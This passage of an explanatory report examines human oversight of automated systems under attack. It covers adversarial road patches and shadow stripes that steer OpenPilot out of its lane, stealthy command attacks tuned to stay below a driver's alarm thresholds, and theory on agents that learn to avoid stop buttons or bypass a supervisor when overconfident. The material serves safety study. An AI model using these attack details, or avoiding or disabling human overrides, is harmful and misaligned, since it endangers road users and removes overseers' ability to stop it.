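where α is the weight of past experience. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 and a user starts at 0.8. An obvious error, which the user evaluates at 0.2, lowers reliance to 0.5, so on the next task the user ignores the machine. If the machine then gives two good answers, each worth 0.8, reliance rises to 0.65 and then to about 0.73, and the user trusts it again.

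An attacker who causes frequent, obvious errors soon loses influence because the user stops following the machine. Fan and colleagues call this a self-limiting loop, but it works only if the user notices the errors. When a failure is silent and nobody discovers the harm, the user continues to rate the machine highly and rely on it heavily.

Losing trust in a machine can itself do damage if the machine is normally more accurate than the user. Suppose a user who is wrong 10% of the time faces ten tasks, and an attacker corrupts the machine's answer on one of them. If the attacker corrupts the first answer and the user never relies on the machine again, the expected number of errors is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If the attacker waits until the last task, the user relies on the machine for the first nine, and the result depends on how often the machine errs when not under attack. If it errs 5% of the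 time, the late attack leads to 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 errors, so the attacker does more harm by destroying trust early. If it errs 20% of the time, the late attack leads to 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 errors and does more harm than the early one.

Fan and colleagues simulated sequences of ten tasks with between zero and ten attacks. The most damaging plan used only two attacks, and two attacks far apart did more harm than two in a row because trust recovered in between. These simulations involved no human subjects. The researchers assumed the fall in trust rather than measuring it, and they also assumed that a user who distrusts the machine forms an independent judgement that the attack cannot affect.

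A 2026 study by the same researchers partly tested the model with human participants. Trust fell gradually when people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and it recovered after a run of honest ones. But trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it, and little carried over from earlier tasks. If that holds more widely, the loop exists but is weaker than the model suggests, and an overseer who has just caught one attack may still accept the next.

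### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If the machine's answer distorts a person's judgement, one remedy is to have the person judge first. A radiologist, for example, would enter a rating before the software showed its own. This prevents harm only if the radiologist can reach the right answer alone, keeps to it after seeing the machine's, and has time for the extra step.

In Yan Chen's experiment, readers working without AI found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, so an independent first judgement could have caught many of them. It would have helped much less with the healthy cases that the tool flagged, because unaided readers cleared only 21% of those.

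People sometimes change their first judgement after seeing an AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, which is a good reason. Others did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, this was the main reason. Judging first therefore records what a person thought but does not guarantee that they will act on it.

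Asking people to make a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice may add little time where they examine every case anyway. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing the advice before and after a provisional decision with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, and found that deciding first did not lengthen the task. However, those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. Deciding first can therefore replace some automation bias with some distrust, which is useful during an attack but less desirable in normal use with an accurate system.

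More recent evidence does not settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The study of residents had them judge first but did not compare that order with the reverse. In a 2026 review, Sánchez proposes forming a view before consulting the AI, but says researchers have yet to estimate the effects.

A hospital could protect the radiologist's first judgement by sending scans on which the radiologist and the program disagree to a second reader who has seen neither answer. Suppose radiologists would find 71 of 100 cancers that the program misses, but abandon a quarter of those correct judgements when the program disagrees. They would end up with about 53, compared with 39 if they saw the program's answer from the start. A second reader could recover some of the 18 they abandoned. If radiologist and program disagreed on one scan in ten, the second reader would add 100 readings per 1,000 scans,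 or about 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, roughly the pace in Chen's experiment.

Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's is less practical when the machine is meant to spare them from looking. A website with millions of pictures could do this only for those that a detector has flagged or for a random sample. A person who approves an AI agent's actions out of habit could first state the action they expect, but would have to do so at every step. A driver cannot record their reading of each road sign before the car responds to it.

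## How much time a person has to take over: the case of driving

A driver whose car starts to leave its lane has a second or two to react, whereas a radiologist who doubts a program's answer can look at the scan again. Researchers who attack driver assistance systems therefore measure how long an attack takes to cause harm and compare it with the takeover time, which is the time a driver needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and regain control.

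Most of this research concerns Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to watch the road at all times. The experiments below mainly use OpenPilot, open-source software that owners can add to more than 300 car models. Researchers choose it because they can inspect and alter its code, whereas the makers of most other systems keep theirs secret.

### Where the figure of 2.5 seconds comes from

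Studies of attacks on cars usually assume a takeover time of 2.5 seconds. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) takes the figure from California's handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook lists an average of 1.75 seconds from seeing a hazard to recognising it, and another 0.75 to 1 second to start acting. It has no separate figure for deciding, which may take longer when the car is steering itself because the driver first has to rule out that the car is avoiding something.

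The two parts add up to between 2.5 and 2.75 seconds. British official guidance and the US National Safety Council both use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid exaggerating their attack's success.

The 2.5-second figure describes braking in ordinary driving, where the driver first has to move a foot to the pedal. Sato and colleagues also apply it to steering, because a driver whose car steers itself is not actively steering. They expect the true time to be longer for someone supervising an automated car, because people come to rely on the automation. They cite a 2019 simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot, in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

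Starting to act is also not the same as preventing the harm. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, add the time the correction takes to work. The driver succeeds only if

time to notice a sign + reaction time + time to correct < time from attack to hazard

In one model of a driver, braking begins 2.5 seconds after the first sign of trouble. It reaches half strength 1.2 seconds after it begins and 95% after 1.5 seconds, so even a driver who spots the problem at once needs about four seconds to brake almost fully. OpenPilot's designers allow much less time for steering errors. They limit how quickly the software can turn the wheel, so that the car takes at least one second to leave its path significantly after a wrong command.

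### Failures with and without a warning

In a warned handover, an alarm signals the driver to take control, ideally while the car is still driving safely. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the error from the car's movement, and by then the car has used up part of the available distance.

Zhou and colleagues simulated attacks on OpenPilot in which malicious software altered the commands to the throttle, brakes and steering. The attacks left the camera's view intact, so they were not adversarial inputs, but the driver likewise has to notice an error and correct it in time. In 1,440 runs, the most refined version of the attack caused 1,201 hazards, such as leaving the lane or following another car too closely, and the system gave no warning before 1,197 of them.

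The researchers also ran a cruder version that always used the largest commands OpenPilot permits. When it targeted only the steering, hazards occurred after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and the simulated driver prevented none of them. When it made the car accelerate, hazards took 3.3 seconds to occur on average, and the driver prevented 83% of them. But accidents fell by only half, because the driver's braking created new hazards in 67% of the runs, for example by stopping the car mid-lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind.

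The refined version kept its commands below the levels that would make the simulated driver suspicious. An acceleration attack then took 5.0 seconds on average to cause a hazard, twice the driver's reaction time. Across all 1,440 runs, however, the driver prevented only one hazard, because nothing prompted the driver to react.

That result depends heavily on the driver model, in which the driver responds to alarms, harsh braking, sudden acceleration or steering, and excessive speed. The model has no rule for a shrinking gap to the vehicle in front, which an attentive person might well notice. The finding that steering attacks leave too little time is more reliable, because it would hold even if the driver noticed the attacks immediately.

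### Road patches that steer a car out of its lane

Sato and colleagues achieved a similar effect by using an adversarial patch against automated lane centering, which finds the lane lines in the camera image, plans a path between them and steers along it. The patch looks like a dirty repair to the road surface. It uses only shades of grey and leaves the real lane lines visible, so people still see the lane correctly while the software detects a bend to one side.

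Because of the limit on steering, one wrong frame can move a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The patch therefore has to mislead the software many times in a row, and each small turn changes the camera's view. So the researchers simulated the car's movement while designing the pattern, to make sure the patch would keep working as it moved the car.

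They tested the attack on 40 recorded drives, half on highways and half on local roads, pushing the car both left and right in each. The attack counted as a success if it brought the car to the lane line within 2.5 seconds. A car 2.13 metres wide, including its mirrors, has 0.735 metres to spare on each side of a 3.6-metre highway lane, and 0.285 metres on the narrower local roads.

The least visible patches succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases and took 0.90 seconds on average. Two versions that were more visible succeeded every time, in about 0.89 seconds. These patches were 24 to 36 metres long. In a separate comparison, a 36-metre patch always worked, while a 12-metre one worked in 66% of cases, so a reliable attack requires covering a long stretch of road.

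Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) when such a patch begins to turn it, and the driver sees the drift from the start.

| Time since the drift began | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 26 m | The car reaches the lane line |
| 1.75 s | 51 m | The driver recognises the problem |
| 2.5 s | 73 m | The driver starts to turn the wheel |

If the car kept drifting at its average sideways speed from the first 0.9 seconds, it would be two metres off course after 2.5 seconds, with its side 1.3 metres into the next lane. A driver beside a wide, empty shoulder would probably recover from that, but one beside a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck would not. Reaching the line is therefore a strict definition of failure, and a driver sometimes has more than 0.9 seconds to take over.

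An alert driver could gain time by reacting to the patch before the car drifts. Sato and colleagues asked 100 people when they would take over. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25% would have done so before the attack took effect. For the two less visible patches, fewer than 15% had decided to take over at least 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the line, and participants treated these patches much like ordinary clean ones. Ignoring such patches is reasonable, since drivers who took control at every road repair would benefit little from lane centering.

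The car's own warnings helped little in a further test with a 2019 Toyota Camry on a dead-end road at 28 mph. The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and fed a recorded attack into the lane detection software instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

| Safety feature | Result in the ten attack trials |
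|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | Never triggered, because it relied on the same lane detection software |
| Forward collision warning | Triggered in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | Never triggered |

A warning 0.46 seconds before impact gives the driver less than a fifth of the assumed takeover time. The lane departure warning failed because it compared the car's position with the false lane and so detected no departure.

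No one has shown the whole attack working on a real road. The researchers printed a patch for a 1:12 scale model of a road, and with a real OpenPilot camera it produced nearly the intended steering angle, 24.5 degrees instead of 23.4. This test and the Camry test cover most steps of the attack separately, but they don't show how often a full-size patch would work on a moving car in traffic.

### How speed changes the driver's chances

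If an attack needs a certain length of road to cause harm, a slower car gives the driver more time to take over. A car covers 11 metres in 2.5 seconds at 10 mph but in 0.4 seconds at 60 mph.

MohajerAnsari, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested an attack that uses sunlight. An attacker puts up a canopy on private land beside a road. Sunlight through two long slots in the canopy makes two bright stripes in its shadow, and lane detection software mistakes them for lane lines. In the simulations, a car that met only one stripe soon went back to following the kerb or the real markings, but with two stripes it treated the space between them as its lane.

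The researchers simulated three outcomes with OpenPilot: driving straight on where the car should turn left, drifting into oncoming traffic, and leaving the road on the right. They tried each with seven shadow lengths, from 10 to 70 metres, for 21 combinations at every speed. They recorded which successful attacks left the driver no more than 2.5 seconds between the start of the deviation and the harm.

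| Speed | Successful attacks out of 21 | Successful attacks that left 2.5 seconds or less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 10 | 0 |
| 15 mph | 12 | 7 |
| 20 mph | 13 | 8 |
| 35 mph | 14 | 14 |
| 60 mph | 11 | 11 |

A driver with average reactions could have intervened in every case at 10 mph, but in no case at 35 mph or more. For example, a 40-metre shadow at the missed turn left the driver 0.98 seconds to take over at 35 mph and 0.42 seconds at 60 mph. The longest time among the published examples is 2.23 seconds, for a 70-metre shadow that steered the car off the road at 35 mph.

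The counts for 10 to 20 mph are less certain than the others because they come from a summary table that does not match the two tables in the paper it should combine, one of successful attacks and one of reaction times. The three tables agree at 35 and 60 mph. The general pattern is also what would be expected from speed and distance.

Having time to react helps only if the driver sees a reason to react. The researchers showed videos of an automated drive to 60 people with driving licences, told them that the study was about weather in a video game, and asked them to press a key whenever something seemed wrong. Participants missed the false lane lines 80% of the time in clear weather and 85% of the time on a wet road. The simulator's own autopilot drove the car in these videos, so participants probably saw the false lines without seeing the car follow them. A swerve would have been a much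 stronger sign of trouble, but it would have come later.

A later version of the paper adds a test in which a real car, a 2022 Honda Civic running OpenPilot, followed two stripes of sunlight into cardboard barriers. The equipment for the attack cost less than $250. The test shows that real sunlight can fool the software, but it is weak evidence about ordinary roads because the marked lane was only 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of a normal highway lane. The attack also needs the sun to cast suitable shadows, which were available at five American locations for only about 2% to 4% of daylight hours with a canopy 5 metres up, and for 9% to 17% with a canopy at 10 metres.

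### Drivers and automatic braking under the same attacks

If a driver is too slow, the car may be able to brake by itself. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared driver intervention, automatic emergency braking, and the two together under identical attacks.

The simulated car travelled at 50 mph towards a slower vehicle. In different runs, that vehicle kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down, stopped suddenly or changed lanes, or another vehicle cut in. The researchers tested these six situations with two starting distances and three kinds of attack, and ran each combination ten times. This made 360 runs for each set of safety measures, or 120 for each kind of attack.

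- The distance attack imitates a patch on the back of the vehicle ahead and makes it appear farther away. It adds 10 metres to the measured gap when the vehicle is within 80 metres, 15 metres when it is within 25 metres, and 38 metres when it is within 20 metres.
- The steering attack imitates a patch on the road and changes the curve that the car intends to follow by 3%.
- The mixed attack combines the two.

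The researchers changed the software's perception output directly, by amounts that earlier studies had reported, rather than showing it pictures of patches. Every run therefore began with an attack that had already fooled the system. Without safety measures, every run ended in an accident.

The simulated driver brakes 2.5 seconds after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration or a vehicle cutting in. It also brakes when the car is speeding or is less than a vehicle's length from the one ahead. It steers back towards the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after the car comes within half a metre of a lane line. Some tests also included a command check, which blocks acceleration or braking beyond set limits.

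| Safety measures | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Steering attack: accidents prevented | Mixed attack: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking on compromised data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and braking on compromised data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
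| Driver, command check and braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The source of the emergency braking system's data mattered most in the distance attack. Emergency braking prevented every accident when it used an independent sensor. When it relied on the same false distance as the rest of the car, it prevented fewer than one accident in five and did worse than the driver.

The braking rule shows why. The system divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It starts braking when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's speed, in metres per second, divided by 3.8. Suppose the car is doing 35 mph behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, so the gap shrinks by 2.2 metres every second. With correct data, braking starts when the time to collision is 4.1 seconds and the gap is 9.2 metres.

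Under attack, the system measures that gap as 47.2 metres and calculates that a collision is 21 seconds away. The attack adds 38 metres to the measurement, so even at the moment of impact the system would calculate 17 seconds, and it never brakes. The simulated driver sees the true gap but becomes alarmed only when it is shorter than a vehicle's length. If that length is 5 metres, the collision is 2.2 seconds away at that point, and the driver starts to brake about 0.3 seconds too late.

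Automatic braking was less useful against the steering attack, which it is not designed to stop. It prevented about 40% of those accidents, largely by chance. The car often sped up towards the vehicle ahead and triggered the brakes, which stopped it before it left the lane.

A driver alone prevented 48% of the accidents from the steering attack, but the driver in the study by Zhou and colleagues prevented none. The two simulations differ in how hard the attack steers and in what they count as a failure, so a driver's chances depend on how sharply the car turns as well as on the driver's reactions. When the researchers cut the road's friction by three-quarters to imitate ice, the share of steering accidents prevented fell from 47% to 18%, with the driver, the command check and compromised braking all active.

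### What faster reactions achieve

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests of the driver alone with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds.

| Reaction time | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Steering attack: accidents prevented | Mixed attack: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
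| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

The decline is uneven, but each percentage comes from 120 runs, so differences of up to about ten points between neighbouring rows may be chance. Reacting faster helped most clearly against the steering attack, where a driver who reacted in 1.0 second prevented nearly twice as many accidents as one who took 3.5 seconds.

Even the fastest simulated driver failed in almost half of the runs against the distance attack, probably because the sign of danger came too late rather than because the driver reacted too slowly. At a closing speed of 20 mph, a gap of 5 metres lasts less than 0.6 seconds, which is too short for anyone to take over. A real driver might become uneasy at 20 or 30 metres and do much better. However, the simulated driver never stops watching the road, so a real driver who was looking at a phone might do much worse.

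### When the safety measures get in each other's way

A driver alone prevented 69% of the accidents from the mixed attack. With the command check and emergency braking added, the share fell to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which took priority over the driver in their simulation and could override a person trying to steer back into the lane. Emergency braking is good at preventing collisions with the vehicle ahead, but most accidents under this attack happened when the car left its lane.

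Their own results make this explanation doubtful. Adding only the command check lowered the driver's success from 69% to 38%, even with no emergency braking to overrule the driver. Adding emergency braking as well raised the figure to 50% or more. The researchers never tested the driver with emergency braking but without the command check, so their data cannot show how much of the loss each one caused. Still, a person's chance of preventing an accident can fall when engineers add safety features without settling how the features should work together.

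The conflict did not appear in the distance attack, because the driver and the system both responded by braking. The driver, the check and independent braking together prevented every accident. When a car has to choose between a driver's steering and its own braking, the right choice depends on which danger is more urgent, and under attack the car's information about that may be wrong.

Replacing the driver with another AI model prevented only 23% to 40% of accidents. The researchers trained a small neural network to take over the controls when OpenPilot's commands looked abnormal, and gave it data that the attack had not altered. In the distance attack, the network avoided nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of the runs.

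These percentages are better for comparing safety measures than for predicting what would happen on the road, because the study ran entirely in simulation, with a driver who follows fixed rules. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly, so the attacks did not cause every accident that the safety measures failed to prevent. The perfect record of independent braking may not hold on the road either, since the real Camry's emergency brakes never triggered in ten collisions. However, the Camry was heading for cardboard boxes outside its lane, while the simulated car was approaching a vehicle directly ahead.

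### What tests on commercial cars add

All four studies attacked OpenPilot, so a weakness in its design could affect all of their results. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of its lane detection model that differed greatly in design, and succeeded at least 90% of the time against each. But a patch made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. An attacker who cannot examine the target car's software should therefore expect to fail more often.

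There is less evidence from commercial cars. In 2019, the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on a stretch of road without lane markings. When Sato and colleagues tested similar lines against OpenPilot on roads with normal markings, a 12-metre set of lines worked in only 2.5% of cases. Real lane lines seem to offer some protection against such simple attacks.

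The best evidence on traffic signs comes from the road tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, in which nearly all the attacks failed, so drivers would rarely have needed to step in. But the few successful attacks made a car miss a stop sign, and a driver can recognise that error only when the car fails to slow down.

Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 35 mph, and the driver expects it to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared. The car would have to start braking 61 metres before the line. If the driver notices at that point that it isn't braking, and takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car travels 39 metres in the meantime. To stop in the remaining 22 metres, the driver has to brake at about 5.5 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. If the driver waited another 1.5 seconds, thinking that the car might just be braking late, the car would cross the line before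 the driver began to brake.

A misread speed limit gives the driver more time to take over. OpenPilot limits its acceleration to 2 metres per second squared. If the Teslas in McAfee's test had sped up at that rate after reading 35 mph as 85, they would have been going about 46 mph when a driver with average reactions reached for the brake, and would have needed 11 seconds to reach 85. Noticing the error is the harder part, because the display may not show the false limit until the car is passing the sign.

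A car could catch some of these errors earlier by checking the lanes it detects against a detailed map and rejecting any that suddenly bend towards a barrier. Driverless taxis already rely on such maps. Sato and colleagues note that makers of ordinary cars generally don't, because the maps are expensive to produce and keep up to date. Small errors in the car's estimate of its own position can also cause false alarms by making a correct lane look wrong.

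## What makes an override command work

A driver who notices an error, judges it correctly and reacts in time still needs a brake that works. Similarly, an override command must reach the machine and bring it to a safe state. For a factory saw, this engineering problem is the only one. Systems that learn from the results of their actions or plan ahead also raise the theoretical question of whether they have a reason to accept the command or to get around it, because being stopped usually keeps them from reaching their goals.

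### Emergency stops and safe states

An emergency stop is a control, usually a large red button, that halts a machine's dangerous movements. A worker who sees a robot arm swing the wrong way can press the button without knowing whether the cause is a worn part or a sticker in front of the camera. But someone has to find the cause before restarting the robot, or it will make the same mistake again.

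The simplest emergency stop cuts the power. This suits machines that stop quickly without power, but a heavy saw blade may need power to brake. The blade might coast for 30 seconds with the power off but stop in 3 seconds with a powered brake. A controlled stop brakes the blade first and then cuts the power, but it works only if the brake's controller is working.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a drone shuts off its motors in midair and falls. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that if a system constructing a building suddenly let go of its heavy machinery, people nearby could be in danger. Taking the unfinished structure down safely might require parts of the system to keep running for hours or days.

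A car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard. A driver who approaches at 65 mph (29 metres per second), reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 143 metres to stop. They will hit the stopped car if a bend or a lorry hides it until they are closer than that.

Engineers who design automated vehicles plan for a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but the car has to steer to reach it, and the only software available to steer may be the software that a patch on the road has just misled. Braking in the lane is simpler but usually less safe than stopping on the shoulder.

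One solution is a fallback controller, a separate and usually simpler system that takes over when the main one fails or a person overrides it. It only has to reach a safe state, so engineers can test it more thoroughly than a system that has to complete the whole trip. It must not rely on the sensor or model that the attack has corrupted, which is also why emergency braking worked much better with an independent sensor. Clean data alone does not make a fallback safe. The replacement network in the driving simulations had clean data and still often let the car leave its lane.

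A fallback controller also needs something to activate it. Engineers can program it to take over when a sensor stops responding, but a silent failure doesn't trigger this takeover, so the person's command may be the only thing that does.

### An independent channel for the command

A stop command should not pass through the part of the system that the attack may have corrupted. A spoken stop command, for example, fails if the attack has also misled the speech recognition system. A button wired to the power supply avoids this problem, but a touchscreen button may not if it only sends a request to the program that is making the error.

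Routine tests can hide a weakness in an override command. Suppose a stop button works in 99% of weekly tests, but its signal goes through the same program that interprets the camera image. The tests measure how often the button works when that program is running normally, and it could work much less often during an attack.

The channel should also fail safely. In many emergency stop circuits, a current has to flow for the machine to run, so a cut wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button. A wireless control can work the same way if the machine stops when it no longer receives a regular signal. Suppose the signal comes every 0.1 seconds and a robotic forklift starts to brake after it misses three signals in a row. At 3 metres per second, it travels about 0.9 metres before it starts to brake.

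This design lets an attacker stop the forklift by jamming the signal. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a drone that loses contact needs a safer response than switching off, such as landing or flying home. An attacker might also send a false stop command. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) suggests that a robot could respond to a digitally signed message, so that only authorised people can interrupt it. But on a factory floor, a stop button should work for anyone who sees the danger.

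Even if an override command reaches the machine, another command may take priority, as automatic braking did over the driver's steering in the simulations. Designers have to decide in advance which command takes priority. The operator also needs independent confirmation that the machine has stopped, because a display that relies on a fooled camera may show it as stationary while it is still moving.

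### Learning to avoid the stop button

A system that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the robot earns for sorting, so it learns to stay indoors even though its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

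The same process could teach a robot to avoid places where people can stop it, or to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not have this effect in the long run. Such an agent eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often people interrupt it.

They achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. While interrupted, the agent follows a separate set of rules, which may tell it to stop moving or to step back from a cliff. Whether it learns to avoid interruptions then depends on how it updates its estimates. After each action, two common learning methods adjust the estimated value of that action towards

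reward + γ × value of the next action

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes, even if an interruption has forced it. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, a forced stop is worth 0, the immediate reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. Q-learning adjusts its estimate towards 9 whether or not anyone interrupts. If people interrupt half the time, Sarsa's target averages 4.5, and the agent starts to avoid the situation.

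Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample for Sarsa, the agent chooses between a route that earns 0.9 per step, where nobody can interrupt it, and a route that earns 1 per step, where people can. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first route is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75, so the agent chooses the first and nobody can interrupt it again. Sarsa becomes safe with a small change: updating its estimates with an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

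The proofs describe how the agent behaves after unlimited experience. They also allow it to ignore some button presses early on, because constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring enough to learn the task. In one version, the agent obeys a press at step t with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, it obeys about 86% of presses after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. A smaller c brings it closer to full obedience from the start, but this proof doesn't cover an agent that obeys every press.

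The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent in a much wider range of environments, but no real computer could run that agent. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. This gap matters because developers often use such methods to train language models.

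Safe interruptibility offers little protection when the operator has seen false data. It removes the agent's incentive to avoid being interrupted, but does not help the operator decide when to interrupt. If an attacker tricks the operator into interrupting repeatedly, a safely interruptible agent at least does not learn to avoid the operator. But the theory also assumes that the designer has specified the right reward, and a robot could learn the wrong behaviour without any interruption if its camera wrongly shows that a delivery is complete.

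### Why uncertainty gives a system a reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system with a working off switch would choose not to disable it. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

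Suppose the person knows U and always decides correctly. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The expected value of waiting is therefore the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain is the smaller of two amounts, the expected harm from acting without asking and the expected benefit lost by switching off without asking.

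The robot benefits from waiting for the person's decision because that decision carries information about U. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, carries no such information, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. If the robot were certain of U, it would learn nothing from the person and would have a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot should sometimes bypass human control because people make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car can work out roughly what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

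### How an adversarial input removes the reason to wait

The following numbers are an illustration, not data from an experiment. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −50 if it is bad. A human supervisor stops 80% of bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. If the system assigns probability p to the action's being good, then

value of acting = 10p − 50(1 − p)

value of waiting = 0.95 × 10p − 0.20 × 50(1 − p)

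| Probability the system assigns to "good" | Acting | Waiting | Switching off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −26.00 | −2.20 | 0 | Switch off |
| 60% | −14.00 | 1.70 | 0 | Wait |
| 90% | 4.00 | 7.55 | 0 | Wait |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.48 | 0 | Act |

At 90%, the system waits because the supervisor would catch most of the bad actions. If an adversarial input raises the probability that the action is good to 99.9%, the system calculates that the supervisor is more likely to block a good action than to catch a bad one, and it acts without waiting. If the action is bad, the loss is 50. The average loss would have been 10 if the system had waited.

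The system is still designed to do what is best for the person. It bypasses the supervisor because its estimate is false, and with these numbers any estimate above about 98.8% has the same effect. As with a confidence threshold, an attacker can therefore remove the human check by raising the system's confidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will not be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems may disable their own off switch. This advice would not stop the attack in the example, because the system there already represents uncertainty.

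A system has more reason to wait for a more careful supervisor. If the supervisor wrongly stopped only 0.1% of good actions, the system would still wait when it was 99.9% sure an action was good. Designers could also require approval for certain actions regardless of the system's estimate. In the example, this loses 0.5 points for each good action and saves 40 for each bad one, so it is worthwhile if more than about one in 81 of the actions it covers is bad. These figures leave out the supervisor's time. If each request took up 4 points' worth of attention, waiting at 90% confidence would be worth only 3.55 points, and the system would do better to act without asking.

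An override works poorly if the attacker has deceived the supervisor too. Suppose false data hides the reasons to intervene, so the supervisor stops only 10% of bad actions instead of 80%. Even if the system leaves its off switch alone and waits for the supervisor, the average loss from a bad action falls only from 50 to 45.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their robot has no other source of information about what the person wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch and gather that information before deciding. An attacker who could tamper with that source would gain another way to get around the person.

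### When the person and the system see different things

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a system that shares a rational person's goals may have a reason not to wait for the person's decision.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

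| Operating system, seen by the person | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks for approval.

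Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the person knows everything it knows. It can also decide alone without loss if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

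A limited message channel can also make the assistant less willing to wait for a person's decision, although it can safely leave the decision to someone who receives everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice, but their results show that giving the operator an extra screen does not necessarily make the assistant more willing to wait.

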